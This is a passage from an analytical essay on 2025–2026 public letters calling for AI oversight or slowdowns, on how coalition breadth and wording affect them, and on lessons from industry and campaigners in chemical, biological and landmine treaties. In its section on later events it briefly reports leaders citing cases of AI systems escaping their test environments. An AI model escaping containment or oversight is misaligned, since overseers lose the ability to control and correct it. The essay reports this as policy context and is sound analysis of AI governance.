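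A small model shows why some coalitions produce a sentence and others a list. Suppose that *n* groups each bring *k* demands, and that any other group tolerates a given demand with probability *t*. If a demand gets into the text only when all the other groups tolerate it, the expected length of the text is

*n* × *k* × *t*ⁿ⁻¹

With five demands per group, this gives the following numbers of demands.

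| Groups | Wary groups (*t* = 0.6) | Tolerant groups (*t* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 16.4 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 19.4 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 13.5 |

Each new group adds demands and a possible veto. Wary groups soon block each other's demands, and ten of them can hardly agree on a sentence. Tolerant groups can keep adding demands for much longer. A union probably doesn't mind if a church wants labels on AI-generated text, so a list of 33 principles is less surprising than it looks.

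Drafters can also raise *t* by making a demand vague enough for everyone to accept. One of the declaration's principles is that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems and creating authentic value". Hardly anyone would object to that, and no company would ever have to admit to breaking it. Polling that the organisers commissioned also suggests that broad principles win wide support, since 83% of respondents agreed with the most popular one, that humanity must remain in control of AI (Hardin, 2026, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*). More detailed demands made some supporters hesitate. Project Liberty Institute endorsed the declaration but noted that the provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration.

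### Adding conditions, or leaving things open

The call for a moratorium came from civil society groups that work on issues including digital rights, labour, gender and racial justice, and the environment. They are probably tolerant of one another's demands, and their text is long and strict. The moratorium would end only after the world had met five conditions. Some of these concern control, such as independent certification that includes ways to contain a model and shut it down. Others go well beyond control, such as a duty on companies to prevent environmental harm throughout their supply chains, with criminal liability for executives.

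Each added condition lowers the chance that governments will meet them all. If they had an independent 70% chance of meeting each one within ten years, their chance of meeting two would be 49%, and their chance of meeting all five would be 17%. A researcher who fears only that AI will escape human control might sign a statement with a condition that addresses that fear but object to waiting for one that doesn't, even though an environmental group might not have joined without the second condition.

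The signatories also rely on testimony from insiders. According to Media Rights Agenda, they point out that developers at some of the largest AI companies "now accept the need to slow" the work. The signatories ask for far more than those developers did. Like Evan Greer, they accept the developers' warning but not the remedy the developers propose.

*We Must Act Now* brings together people who build AI and people who study its effects on workers. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* lists OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark alongside the economist Daron Acemoglu, who wants to redirect AI for the benefit of workers. They agreed on fairly little. MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) quotes the statement as saying that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must "build the incentives, guardrails,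 and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people.

Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, objects that the economists' July statement gives nobody a specific obligation. It left open who would pay for the guardrails and who would control the institutions, and he thinks the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI filled the gap with institutions of their own design. The first of these designs appeared in June, before the statement, so not all of them can be responses to it. But he is right that a vague request for institutions favours whoever already has a plan for them.

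Görgen also notes that most signatories work in the United States or Europe, but job losses could be worst in countries that export the services AI is becoming able to perform. An economist from one of those countries might have asked for the statement to include a sentence about them.

Vague wording can come from uncertainty as well as compromise. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in Fortune that the economists don't claim to have answers. If 200 experts don't know what to do, a detailed plan signed by them would be misleading.

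A coalition can be varied and still make specific proposals if it keeps to a narrow subject. In July 2026, more than 50 organisations and experts from every continent proposed ten concrete measures to make AI safe for children, Save the Children reports. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). They also wanted developers to isolate such systems from outside networks at first. Neither group had to agree on a text that also covered superintelligence, jobs and the family.

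### Mild wording and its critics

Drafters face the same problem when all the signatories are insiders, because employees of rival companies also disagree. Mowshowitz makes the most explicit case for mild wording in his defence of *Pacing the Frontier*. He places the text on the "Pareto frontier" of content and signatories, meaning that no other wording would have conveyed more without losing signatories. Besides the word "pace", he credits the letter's request for preparation instead of action, which let people sign without agreeing on whether it is time to slow down.

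Nate Soares went through the text clause by clause, and Mowshowitz replied to most of his points.

| Wording | Soares's objection | Mowshowitz's reply |
|---|---|---|
| AI could help create "a dramatically better future" | Engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse would not begin with how much it could improve commutes | He too found this the softest sentence and regrets it |
| "To realize AI's potential" | This treats AI as a good thing that needs a little extra care, when it could wipe people out | Too harsh, but he would have preferred "potential upside" |
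| "address emerging risks" | Readers will think of models that break into other companies, while signatories mean the replacement of humanity | The ambiguity is deliberate, and correct |
| "develop security measures" | Human security measures are futile against machines that keep improving themselves | They are necessary, and people can argue later about whether they are sufficient |
| "Building on work already underway" | The companies are pretending to have things under control | The phrase ties the request to existing policy to win over the White House |

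Soares was still glad the statement exists, but he complained that people in a mature field of engineering would consider such a response to a deadly risk laughably negligent.

The Pareto argument does not really answer Soares. A much blunter letter with far fewer signatories could be on the same frontier, as long as no other equally blunt wording would attract more people. Mowshowitz still has to show that the organisers chose the right point on the frontier, which depends on what the letter is for. If the aim is to show officials that people throughout the industry are worried, a thousand names under mild wording would probably be more effective than a hundred under harsh wording. Soares has the better argument if the aim is to tell the public how bad things could get.

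Mild wording also hides how much the signatories disagree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who signed, wrote that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. A colleague who posts as @viemccoy also signed but wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Their disagreement does little harm while the signatories are only asking for tools, since both want the tools to exist, but it will matter once officials ask when to use them.

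Organisers could recover some of the lost information by letting people sign a mild text and tick a box if they also support a stronger one that calls for a stop. Readers would then see how many people supported each. Organisers might not want this, because if 1,200 people signed and 300 of them ticked the box, opponents could report that three quarters of the signatories had declined to support a stop.

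### Four letters compared

*Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, November 2026) compared *Centering Human Rights* with three other letters. One was *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatories by then. The other two were about independent evaluation of AI systems. One of these came from a network of evaluators and had more than 200 signatories, and the other came from researchers at two US think tanks and had 141.

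Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which brings technology companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. He discloses that the network co-leads MAP-AI, the project behind *Centering Human Rights*, with a research centre at National Law University Delhi. In May, MAP-AI had urged the United Nations to give civil society, academics and the global majority a larger role in its talks on AI, according to the network's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* (2026). He therefore has an interest in both that letter and the idea that different groups should work together more.

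He found that all four groups of signatories were reacting at least partly to the speed of AI development and wanted independent oversight, and three also wanted shared standards. But relatively few people had signed more than one letter, the priorities differed, and the organisers had worked at about the same time without coordinating. He concludes that the field critically lacks coordination.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds. His evidence that *Pacing the Frontier* supports independent oversight is a phrase about buying time to "strengthen oversight", and the signatories did not specify that it should be independent. The eligibility rules also partly explain the small overlap, because academics and campaigners could not sign *Pacing the Frontier* even if they agreed with all of it. AI employees could sign at least one of the others, and some company staff signed the think tanks'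 letter.

More coordination may not help. Four groups reaching a similar conclusion separately is better evidence for it than one text that all four negotiated. Officials may find four requests harder to act on than one, but they also learn which demands only one group cares about.

Other statements share many signatories. Bengio signed the superintelligence statement, the declaration, the economists' statement and the October letter on cyberattacks. Acemoglu signed the first three. Their names may draw more attention to each text, but adding up the distinguished supporters of all these statements would count the same people several times.

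### Whether breadth persuades anyone

A broad coalition could make a statement more persuasive in two ways. People trust different messengers, and someone who would ignore Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, may listen to Bannon. Agreement between people who rarely agree is also informative, because shared political loyalty can't explain it.

Researchers seem to have run few, if any, experiments that keep a warning about AI the same and vary only who delivers it. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) came close in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, but they varied the message instead. In three experiments with 10,800 participants, some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe without making them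 less worried about immediate harms. This is mildly encouraging for coalitions that want to warn about extinction and lost jobs in the same statement, though it does not show that regulators can attend to both.

Climate researchers have tested whether agreement among experts persuades the public. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of the scientific agreement rose substantially, by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and their support for public action did not directly increase. A stronger message, which added that scientists agree climate change is a crisis, worked equally well.

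If warnings about AI work similarly, people may learn from a letter what experts think without changing much of what they want from the government. Even that may be too optimistic, because the climate message gave a percentage of all climate scientists, whereas a list of signatories cannot show what share of all experts agree. The result for the stronger version slightly supports Mowshowitz's position, since the harsher wording was no more effective with the public.

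Who delivers a message can matter a great deal when politics is involved. In 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) told a randomly chosen subset of 4,260 participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* much less, and their requests for its vaccine articles fell by more than a third. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters trusted the journal slightly more, but most of those gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

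Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, tested how persuasive people are when they speak against their party's usual position. They corrected false claims about the scientific consensus and attributed the corrections to Republicans, Democrats or scientists. Corrections from Republicans were the most persuasive. That supports the effort to recruit Bannon and Beck, at least if their audiences see them as disagreeing with their own side.

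A mixed list gives nearly every reader someone to trust and someone to dislike, and these experiments do not show which matters more. *Nature* lost far more trust among Trump supporters than it gained among Biden supporters, which suggests that disliked names could reduce trust in a statement. But the comparison is imperfect because *Nature* had taken a side in an election, unlike a list that includes both Bannon and Rice.

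It would be easy to find out. Researchers could show people the same text with scientists' names, AI employees' names, a mixed coalition or no names at all, and ask whether they support the request. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two versions, they would need about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

people per version, or roughly 6,300 for all four. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend up to $8 million on advertisements about AI in five US states, according to Hardin, and the experiment would cost a tiny fraction of that.

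Policymakers may react differently from the public. An anonymous commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, called *Pacing the Frontier* and *We Must Act Now* extremely useful. In the commenter's experience, policymakers know that they don't know what is important, and credible public signals "give them cover" to act. This is one person's impression, but surveys of the public would miss such an effect.

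### What happened afterwards

No government has adopted the prohibition on superintelligence. Tegmark told CBS News that he wrote to the chief executives of all the major US developers without expecting them to sign. Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter in 2023 while quietly founding an AI company, was among the executives who did not sign this time, People Matters reports. Tegmark also wanted to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in, and Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director at the time, wanted "social permission for people to talk about it". The organisers got at least some of that permission, since unions and churches endorsed the same demand five months later.

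The declaration's demands about children seem to have attracted allies more easily. The institute announced on 9 March that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had directed state agencies to work with it on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This was only five days after the declaration, so the two sides had presumably been talking for some time. Even so, it suggests that an organisation best known for warning about extinction gained access to a Republican governor through a subject that parents care about.

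*We Must Act Now* has not led to any law or institution so far. Developers did not stop work when civil society called for a moratorium. Around the same time, six AI companies signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which had no formal enforcement mechanism. In October the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. It is too early to judge *Centering Human Rights*.

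In an earlier appeal in September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and senior employees of frontier developers, called for international "red lines" that AI must not cross, to be set by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that they suggested possible routes to a treaty but demanded no concrete next steps.

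On 21 September 2026, 22 political leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and South Africa, asked developers for mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that they also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI systems reach certain thresholds. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. The statement is not binding and, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, does not outright propose a slowdown.

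Nothing shows that the leaders acted because of a letter. They cited recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments, and warnings from scientists and technology executives. Those incidents would have alarmed them without any letter, although earlier appeals may have better prepared them to respond. The civil society moratorium call and *Centering Human Rights* cannot have contributed, because they came later. Aguirre (2026) welcomed the leaders' call three days afterward in *Statement*, but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency.

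## How industry took part in chemical and biological weapons control

The political leaders who called for oversight of AI in September 2026 wanted UN members to explore an institution that could set standards. Whoever writes those standards will need to know how developers train and test their models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers. Diplomats who negotiated controls on chemical and biological weapons depended on manufacturers in much the same way. The chemical talks produced a treaty that lets international inspectors into private factories, but the biological talks collapsed.

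The obvious risk of letting companies help is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. Capture is hard to recognise because companies that capture a rule and companies that only inform it both attend the meetings, explain their business and ask for changes, usually to make the rule less strict.

Suppose inspectors want access to ten areas of a factory, three of which contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. An official who knew everything the company knows would ask for the other seven, but the company would rather open only two. If the company explains its processes and the final rule covers seven areas, it has given officials knowledge they lacked, whereas if the rule covers two, it has captured the officials. Someone who sees only that the number fell cannot tell which happened.

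Other evidence can help in judging a company's claims and the rules it proposes. Somebody without a stake may have checked the claims, for instance by visiting the plant. A rule whose costs fall on the firms that proposed it is less suspicious than one that burdens their smaller competitors. A firm that only wants to protect a recipe should be willing to prove its innocence without revealing it. Finally, one can check whether the exemptions in the finished rule would let a firm hide violations.

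### What companies do under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in April 1997. It defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than banning poisons outright, because chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which were early military gases, are also everyday industrial materials. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and holds a type and quantity that fit that use. Perry Robinson (1998), in *The CWC Verification Regime*, points out that this definition also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

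Inspectors cannot verify what someone intends to do with a chemical, so the Chemical Weapons Convention also lists 43 chemicals or families of chemicals in three schedules. Companies have to declare the sites where they handle more than a given amount of these in a year.

| Chemicals | Example | Yearly amount above which a site must be declared |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Nerve gases | 0.1 kg, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes |
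| Schedule 2: a significant risk, some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas | 1 tonne made, processed or consumed (less for three of the chemicals) |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial quantities | Hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes made |
| Most other organic chemicals | Many ordinary industrial products | 200 tonnes made, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

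A company sends its figures to an office of its own government, the national authority. The government then declares them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The negotiators chose this route partly to reassure companies, which were already used to giving their governments confidential information.

If a site handles enough of a listed chemical, OPCW inspectors can visit it routinely, perhaps once every three years by Perry Robinson's estimate. An agreement between the OPCW and the government confines them to the parts of the site that handle the declared chemicals. The day after an inspection, the inspectors go through a preliminary report with the company and the government, and list every sample and document they are taking away. The government receives a final report within another ten days and can attach its comments.

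Routine inspections cover only declared sites, so any member state can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state. The OPCW's Executive Council can block a frivolous or abusive request, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The challenged government then has up to about five days to prepare the site. Under what the treaty calls managed access, its staff may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that the inspectors choose. The government must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. By mid-1998, governments had held practice runs, but no state had requested a real challenge inspection.

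Governments can assign one of three levels of confidentiality to the information they declare, and the OPCW must protect it accordingly. Other member states can see the data they need to check that everyone is complying, but the public can't. The OPCW's director-general complained that some governments marked too much as secret. Perry Robinson found that outsiders could hardly tell, even in broad terms, how well the treaty was working. Companies were protected partly by rules that kept civil society from checking compliance.

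### What the chemical industry contributed

Chemical companies took part long before the Chemical Weapons Convention was ready to sign. According to *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2012), the Pugwash scientists began holding workshops on chemical disarmament in 1974, and in the late 1970s they visited chemical plants in West Germany, Sweden and the United States. At these meetings, diplomats could talk with experts from industry and academia about questions that were not yet ready for negotiation. At a 1989 conference in Canberra, the world's chemical industry gave its full support to a global ban on chemical weapons.

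Senior industry representatives were involved throughout the formal talks on inspections. Perry Robinson lists three concessions that mattered to them: strict confidentiality rules, a tight limit on the number of routine inspections in each country, and agreements that keep inspectors to declared areas.

American manufacturers helped draft the Chemical Weapons Convention's reporting and inspection procedures and ran their own tests of them, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, a White House fact sheet archived by the Federation of American Scientists. Their trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented more than 90% of US capacity for basic chemicals, told Americans, "we helped write the provisions". Trapp reports that after the treaty took effect, companies also opened their plants to train OPCW inspectors.

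Industry may have mattered most in the US Senate, which had to approve the treaty. Opponents claimed that it would burden 8,000 companies. The White House put the number at about 2,000, and said that some 1,800 of these would only have to tick a box about how much they produced, while around 140 were likely to face routine inspections. The White House wanted the treaty approved, but the companies themselves backed its figures. Mahley (2010), in *A Personal Assessment of the BWC Protocol Negotiations*, thinks ratification would have been "out of the question" without the industry's support. Donald Mahley had experience of negotiating without such support, because he led the US delegation in the later talks on biological weapons.

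Most of the evidence suggests that the chemical industry supplied knowledge but did not shape the treaty to serve its own interests. Many of the 140 companies that expected inspections belonged to the association that campaigned for those inspections, while the burden on small firms was light. Companies advised and drafted, but governments made the decisions. It would also be hard to use the exemptions to hide violations, because a challenge inspection can reach any site that routine inspections miss.

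Companies still made small gains. Perry Robinson doubts that yearly tonnage is the best way to find the plants that are easiest to abuse. In 2008 the industry's world body, the International Council of Chemical Associations, argued in *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* that routine inspections exist to build confidence, not to detect violations. It wanted governments to pursue any suspicion through a challenge inspection instead of making routine ones more intensive. That is convenient for companies, since a challenge inspection happens only if one government is prepared to accuse another. But the council also wanted all countries to join the convention, better-informed inspectors and a choice of sites based on risk, which suggests that the industry was not trying to escape scrutiny.

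### Why large manufacturers wanted the treaty

Chemical companies could support the ban on chemical weapons with little loss of business because they did not sell poison gas. Mahley recalls that they tried very hard to be seen as cooperative. They were also used to safety inspectors and auditors, so a few more inspections each decade changed little for them.

A treaty could even help chemical companies against foreign competitors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association said the treaty would raise other countries' export controls to the standard American firms already had to meet. The international council similarly asked for the rules to apply everywhere, so that no company had to bear costs its rivals avoided.

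American chemical manufacturers would have lost sales if the Senate had refused to ratify the treaty. Starting three years after the treaty took effect, members could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. The negotiators meant this ban to put pressure on rogue states, but it would have hit American exporters just as hard. The manufacturers estimated that $600 million a year in sales was at risk. Such pressure grows as more countries join. A company outside the treaty that exports $10 million of these chemicals loses $1 million in sales if member states make up a tenth of its market, and $9 million if they make up nine tenths.

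The threat to exports cannot be the only explanation, since the association had supported the treaty for more than a decade by the time of the ratification debate. An unpublished conference paper, *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), cites this case as evidence that companies occasionally pursue "more enlightened ends" than profit. The companies may have done so here, but profit and principle both favoured the treaty, so the case doesn't show what they would have done if the two had conflicted.

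### The protocol on biological weapons

The drug industry's main association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), also backed ratification of the chemical treaty. It was much less willing to accept similar inspections for biological weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but originally came with no system for checking that members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then hid a huge weapons programme partly inside its civilian drug and biotechnology industry. In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol to make cheating harder. The draft had three main elements:

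- Governments would declare their biodefence programmes, high-security laboratories, vaccine factories and certain other sites.
- Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites even if nobody suspected anything.
- A state that did suspect a violation could ask for an investigation.

By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned 343 pages of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. On 25 July Mahley announced that the United States could not support the compromise, even with changes. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), he argued that the protocol would do little to deter cheating and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

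### What drug companies objected to

American drug companies had already experienced biological inspections. In the early 1990s, after the United States and Britain demanded to see suspected Soviet weapons sites, Moscow won the right to visit American and British sites in return. Soviet visitors went to a few US commercial plants. They accused nobody, but according to Mahley they were quick to say they could not "rule out" that someone might divert the equipment to weapons. No company can disprove that, because the same tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon. The companies they visited eagerly told others about the experience.

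Drug companies also worried that inspectors might learn trade secrets just by looking at a production line. One manufacturer kept its market after its patent ran out because its version of a drug was purer than the generic ones, in at least one case by as little as three per cent, and inspectors might see how it achieved this. Chemical plants had solved this problem by letting inspectors take samples only at points where no secret catalyst was present, or by restricting their view of control panels. Mahley concluded that nothing equivalent would work for American drug plants.

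At first many companies thought that the protocol would not affect them. The draft focused on sites that worked at the two highest of four levels of biological safety, and most manufacturers classed their plants at level two. US negotiators then made friendly practice visits and found that plants were following procedures that amounted to level three, usually to satisfy the drug regulator. Far more American sites would therefore be open to inspection than anyone had expected. These visits by people from outside the industry showed that companies had underestimated the protocol's burden on them.

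In August 2000, experts from PhRMA and arms control specialists from the Federation of American Scientists published a joint paper (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*). Both groups supported yearly declarations and investigations of suspected violations. They disagreed about visits when no violation was suspected, which the scientists considered essential and the industry considered too great a risk to its secrets and reputation.

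The industry also thought such visits would be useless. Companies would know the date well in advance, and one that was cheating could flush its pipes with bleach before anyone arrived, as Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld.

### How arms control scientists replied

The reply to the bleach argument was that visits could be useful even if they never caught anyone. The Arms Control Association attributes this reasoning to Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA. A government that wants germ weapons would prefer to hide the work in a real factory, which gives it an excuse to buy the equipment. If inspectors might visit the factory, the government will probably move the work to a secret site, where it has no such excuse and any sign of activity looks suspicious.

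A hypothetical example shows what each side had right. Suppose a country declares 100 plants and inspectors visit five at random each year. The chance that they visit a plant hiding a weapons programme within five years is 23%. If only one visit in four finds anything suspicious, the chance of exposure is about 6%. The companies were right that visits would rarely catch a cheat. But a government that fears exposure may not accept even a 6% risk when it can hide the work elsewhere, so MacEachin's argument holds if building a secret site is expensive or easy to notice. Mahley's officials doubted that it was either, since a germ weapons programme can be very small.

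To protect trade secrets, the scientists proposed managed access, much as in the chemical treaty. Klotz and colleagues wanted US law to let the site's own managers, rather than the government, decide what inspectors could see. If managers refused a request, they would have to offer another way to answer the inspectors' question. Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford had noted earlier that the negotiators' mandate already required them to protect commercial secrets. Another argument was that, in fairness, the United States had to accept inspections at home if it wanted to inspect plants in Russia and Iran. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls this principle the golden rule of arms control.

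These are decent answers, but they do not fully address production lines whose secrets a visitor could learn at a glance. Only trials in working plants could have shown how common such lines are. Congress had called for a series of trials in 1999, and the practice visits showed how much negotiators could learn from them. After the talks failed, a group of biopharmaceutical experts proposed guidelines for trial inspections that they believed could "resuscitate the bioweapons ban", as Inside Defense reported. CSIS (2004), a report from a Washington think tank, acknowledges the chemical industry's association for sharing lessons from its own trials, an exchange that would have been far more useful ten years earlier.

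### Whether industry sank the protocol

When news leaked in 2001 that the Bush administration meant to reject the protocol, Democracy Now!'s *Confidential Bush Administration Review Urges Scrapping Protocol Enforcing Ban of Biologicalweapons* named drug and biotechnology companies among the protocol's most powerful opponents. The official reasons partly support this. Mahley said in Geneva that visitors could infer a company's market and profits from the size of its equipment, a worry that presumably came from companies.

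But the US government had its own, older doubts. According to Ward's *The BWC Protocol* (2004), it blocked talks on verification in 1991 because it believed that no international system could verify the ban. Ten years later Mahley told the other delegations that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information. The United States had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and they kept changing. If the government believed this, it would have had reason to reject the protocol even with the drug companies' support.

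The Pentagon also had secrets to protect. Mahley said the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and therefore the most to lose. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, gives American unwillingness to open such work to international scrutiny as another reason for the rejection.

Other governments also made agreement harder, and the talks required consensus. Kenneth Ward, Mahley's deputy for most of the negotiation, describes Russia pressing for definitions and permitted quantities that could have shielded illegal work. Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to weaken export controls. Ward thinks the talks would have failed even without the American announcement. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Modest Progress* agrees that hard-line non-aligned countries were no keener on a protocol than the United States seemed to be. Jez Littlewood,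 whose insider history of the talks Tucker discusses in *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, also thinks the text was further from completion than some later claimed.

Ward and Mahley both worked for the government that rejected the protocol, so they had a reason to spread the blame. Mahley is more believable when he criticises his own side. He admits that finishing the protocol was never a priority for senior American leaders, and that officials found fault with other countries' ideas without developing enough of their own. Dando and Whitby, who had supported the protocol from outside government, use these admissions against him in *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination* (2024). Pearson, Dando and Sims had already argued in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol: A Huge Mistake Based on Illogical Assessments* (2001) that the United States judged the protocol mainly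 by its own national standards rather than by the negotiators' mandate, which it had agreed to and helped draw up.

The 2007 conference paper concludes that drug companies played only a minor role in the decision. That seems roughly right for July 2001, when the government had enough reasons of its own, but it probably understates the effect of the industry's lack of enthusiasm before then. Enthusiastic companies could have pushed an indifferent administration to look for better ideas and promised it votes in the Senate, as chemical companies had. Mahley is not sure anyone could have won such support from the drug industry, but he considers it crucial to ratification.

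In 2022 the United States agreed to reopen the subject and explore "possible verification measures", and the members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group. Two years later, Dando and Whitby still thought rapid progress was unlikely.

### Which of these conditions AI developers meet

The chemical companies were helpful mainly because they could give up chemical weapons and keep their business. AI developers are in the same position with some rules. None of their businesses depends on helping people build biological weapons, so their advice on preventing that deserves about as much trust as the chemical industry's did. But rules on the pace of AI development would restrain the product itself, so developers' advice on those rules needs far more checking.

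Inspectors also need to check compliance without seeing a company's trade secrets. In this respect frontier developers look more like drug companies. An inspector who wants to know whether a developer is automating its research may need to see its training methods, which would also be valuable to its rivals. If Fujimoto and Benz are right that AI has nothing comparable to the neutron detector for missiles, nobody has yet found a way to do this check without exposing those secrets. As with chemicals, inspectors would at least know where to start, because training a frontier model takes very large data centres. A finished model, however, can be copied to many more places.

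Chemical companies stood to lose money if their country stayed out of the treaty. AI developers face no such penalty because there is no agreement on pacing AI development. Governments could create a penalty, for example by allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that accept inspections. Until they do, a developer may gain by refusing to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The chemical industry was also nearly united, and it supported specific procedures for its own plants. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Meta has not, and nobody has designed the tools requested in the text. Developers could go further before there is a treaty by inviting officials and independent scientists to hold a trial inspection at a data centre. They could let the inspectors publish what they could verify and which secrets they could not avoid seeing.

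## How campaigners and survivors shaped weapons treaties

Negotiators on biological weapons could not produce a treaty unless every government agreed. The same rule stalled talks on landmines in 1996, so the governments that wanted a ban left and wrote one among themselves. The outsiders who pushed them hardest were human rights groups, doctors, deminers and people injured by mines.

### Leaving the consensus talks

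An antipersonnel mine explodes when anyone steps on it or comes close, whether a soldier or a child, even after the war is over. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricted these mines without banning them. In October 1992, six organisations, including Handicap International, Human Rights Watch and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Jody Williams, its first coordinator, writes in a foreword for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2019) that the old rules put the needs of armies before the lives and limbs of civilians.

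Diplomats had been discussing how armies could use mines responsibly. The campaigners wanted them to discuss what mines did to farmers and children after the armies had gone. This also changed whose knowledge counted, because surgeons know more than generals about mine injuries, though less about defending a border. Medical staff at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a neutral body that helps victims of war, had been reporting those injuries for years. In 1994 the ICRC's president declared that only a worldwide ban would work.

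Governments spent two and a half years reviewing the CCW's rules on mines. When the review ended in May 1996, more than 40 wanted a total ban, but the rest could block it. Canada invited the supporters to Ottawa that October. In his closing speech, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Nobody had warned the delegates, and Williams recalls that even some governments in favour of a ban felt shut out.

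*An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC's delegation, describes the fourteen months that followed. Austria wrote a draft and revised it after meetings in Vienna and Bonn. In Brussels that June, 97 of the 156 governments present signed a declaration that called for a complete ban and sent Austria's third draft to a final conference in Oslo. Only governments that supported the declaration could vote there, and a two-thirds majority was enough if they could not reach consensus. Limiting the vote to supporters kept opponents from weakening the text, but it also meant that the text was an agreement among countries that already agreed on the main point.

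The campaigners had no vote in Oslo, where they sat as observers beside the ICRC and the UN, but they influenced the treaty's wording. The CCW defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode near a person, so a government could keep a mine by claiming it had another primary purpose. The campaign and the ICRC wanted "primarily" removed, and Austria's second draft left it out. The campaign failed to get a clause expressly binding rebel groups as well as governments, although many such groups have since promised to respect the ban.

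The United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the South's border, and another for mines packed together with other weapons. The other delegations refused both. They also considered a transition period for any country that needed one, but dropped the idea when the Americans did not think it would enable the United States to join soon.

The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September 1997, and 121 governments signed it in Ottawa that December. The campaign and Williams shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize. Maslen and Herby also credit the South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, and the press attention that followed the death of Diana, Princess of Wales, the day before the conference opened. They also describe a useful division of labour, in which the campaigners could criticise governments by name, while the ICRC, which has to stay neutral, could talk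 to military officers who would not have met the campaigners.

### What survivors changed in the text

The campaign had asked for more help for mine victims since 1992. But some governments and even some campaigners were indifferent or opposed to a treaty clause requiring that help, according to *The origins and influence of victim assistance* (Docherty and Sanders-Zakre, 2023). People who campaign on behalf of victims evidently don't always want the same things as the victims. Jerry White and Kenneth Rutherford, who had both survived mine explosions, founded the Landmine Survivors Network in 1996 partly to make sure that the campaign itself represented survivors fairly. Rutherford complained that people treated survivors as "poster children" for the harm that mines do.

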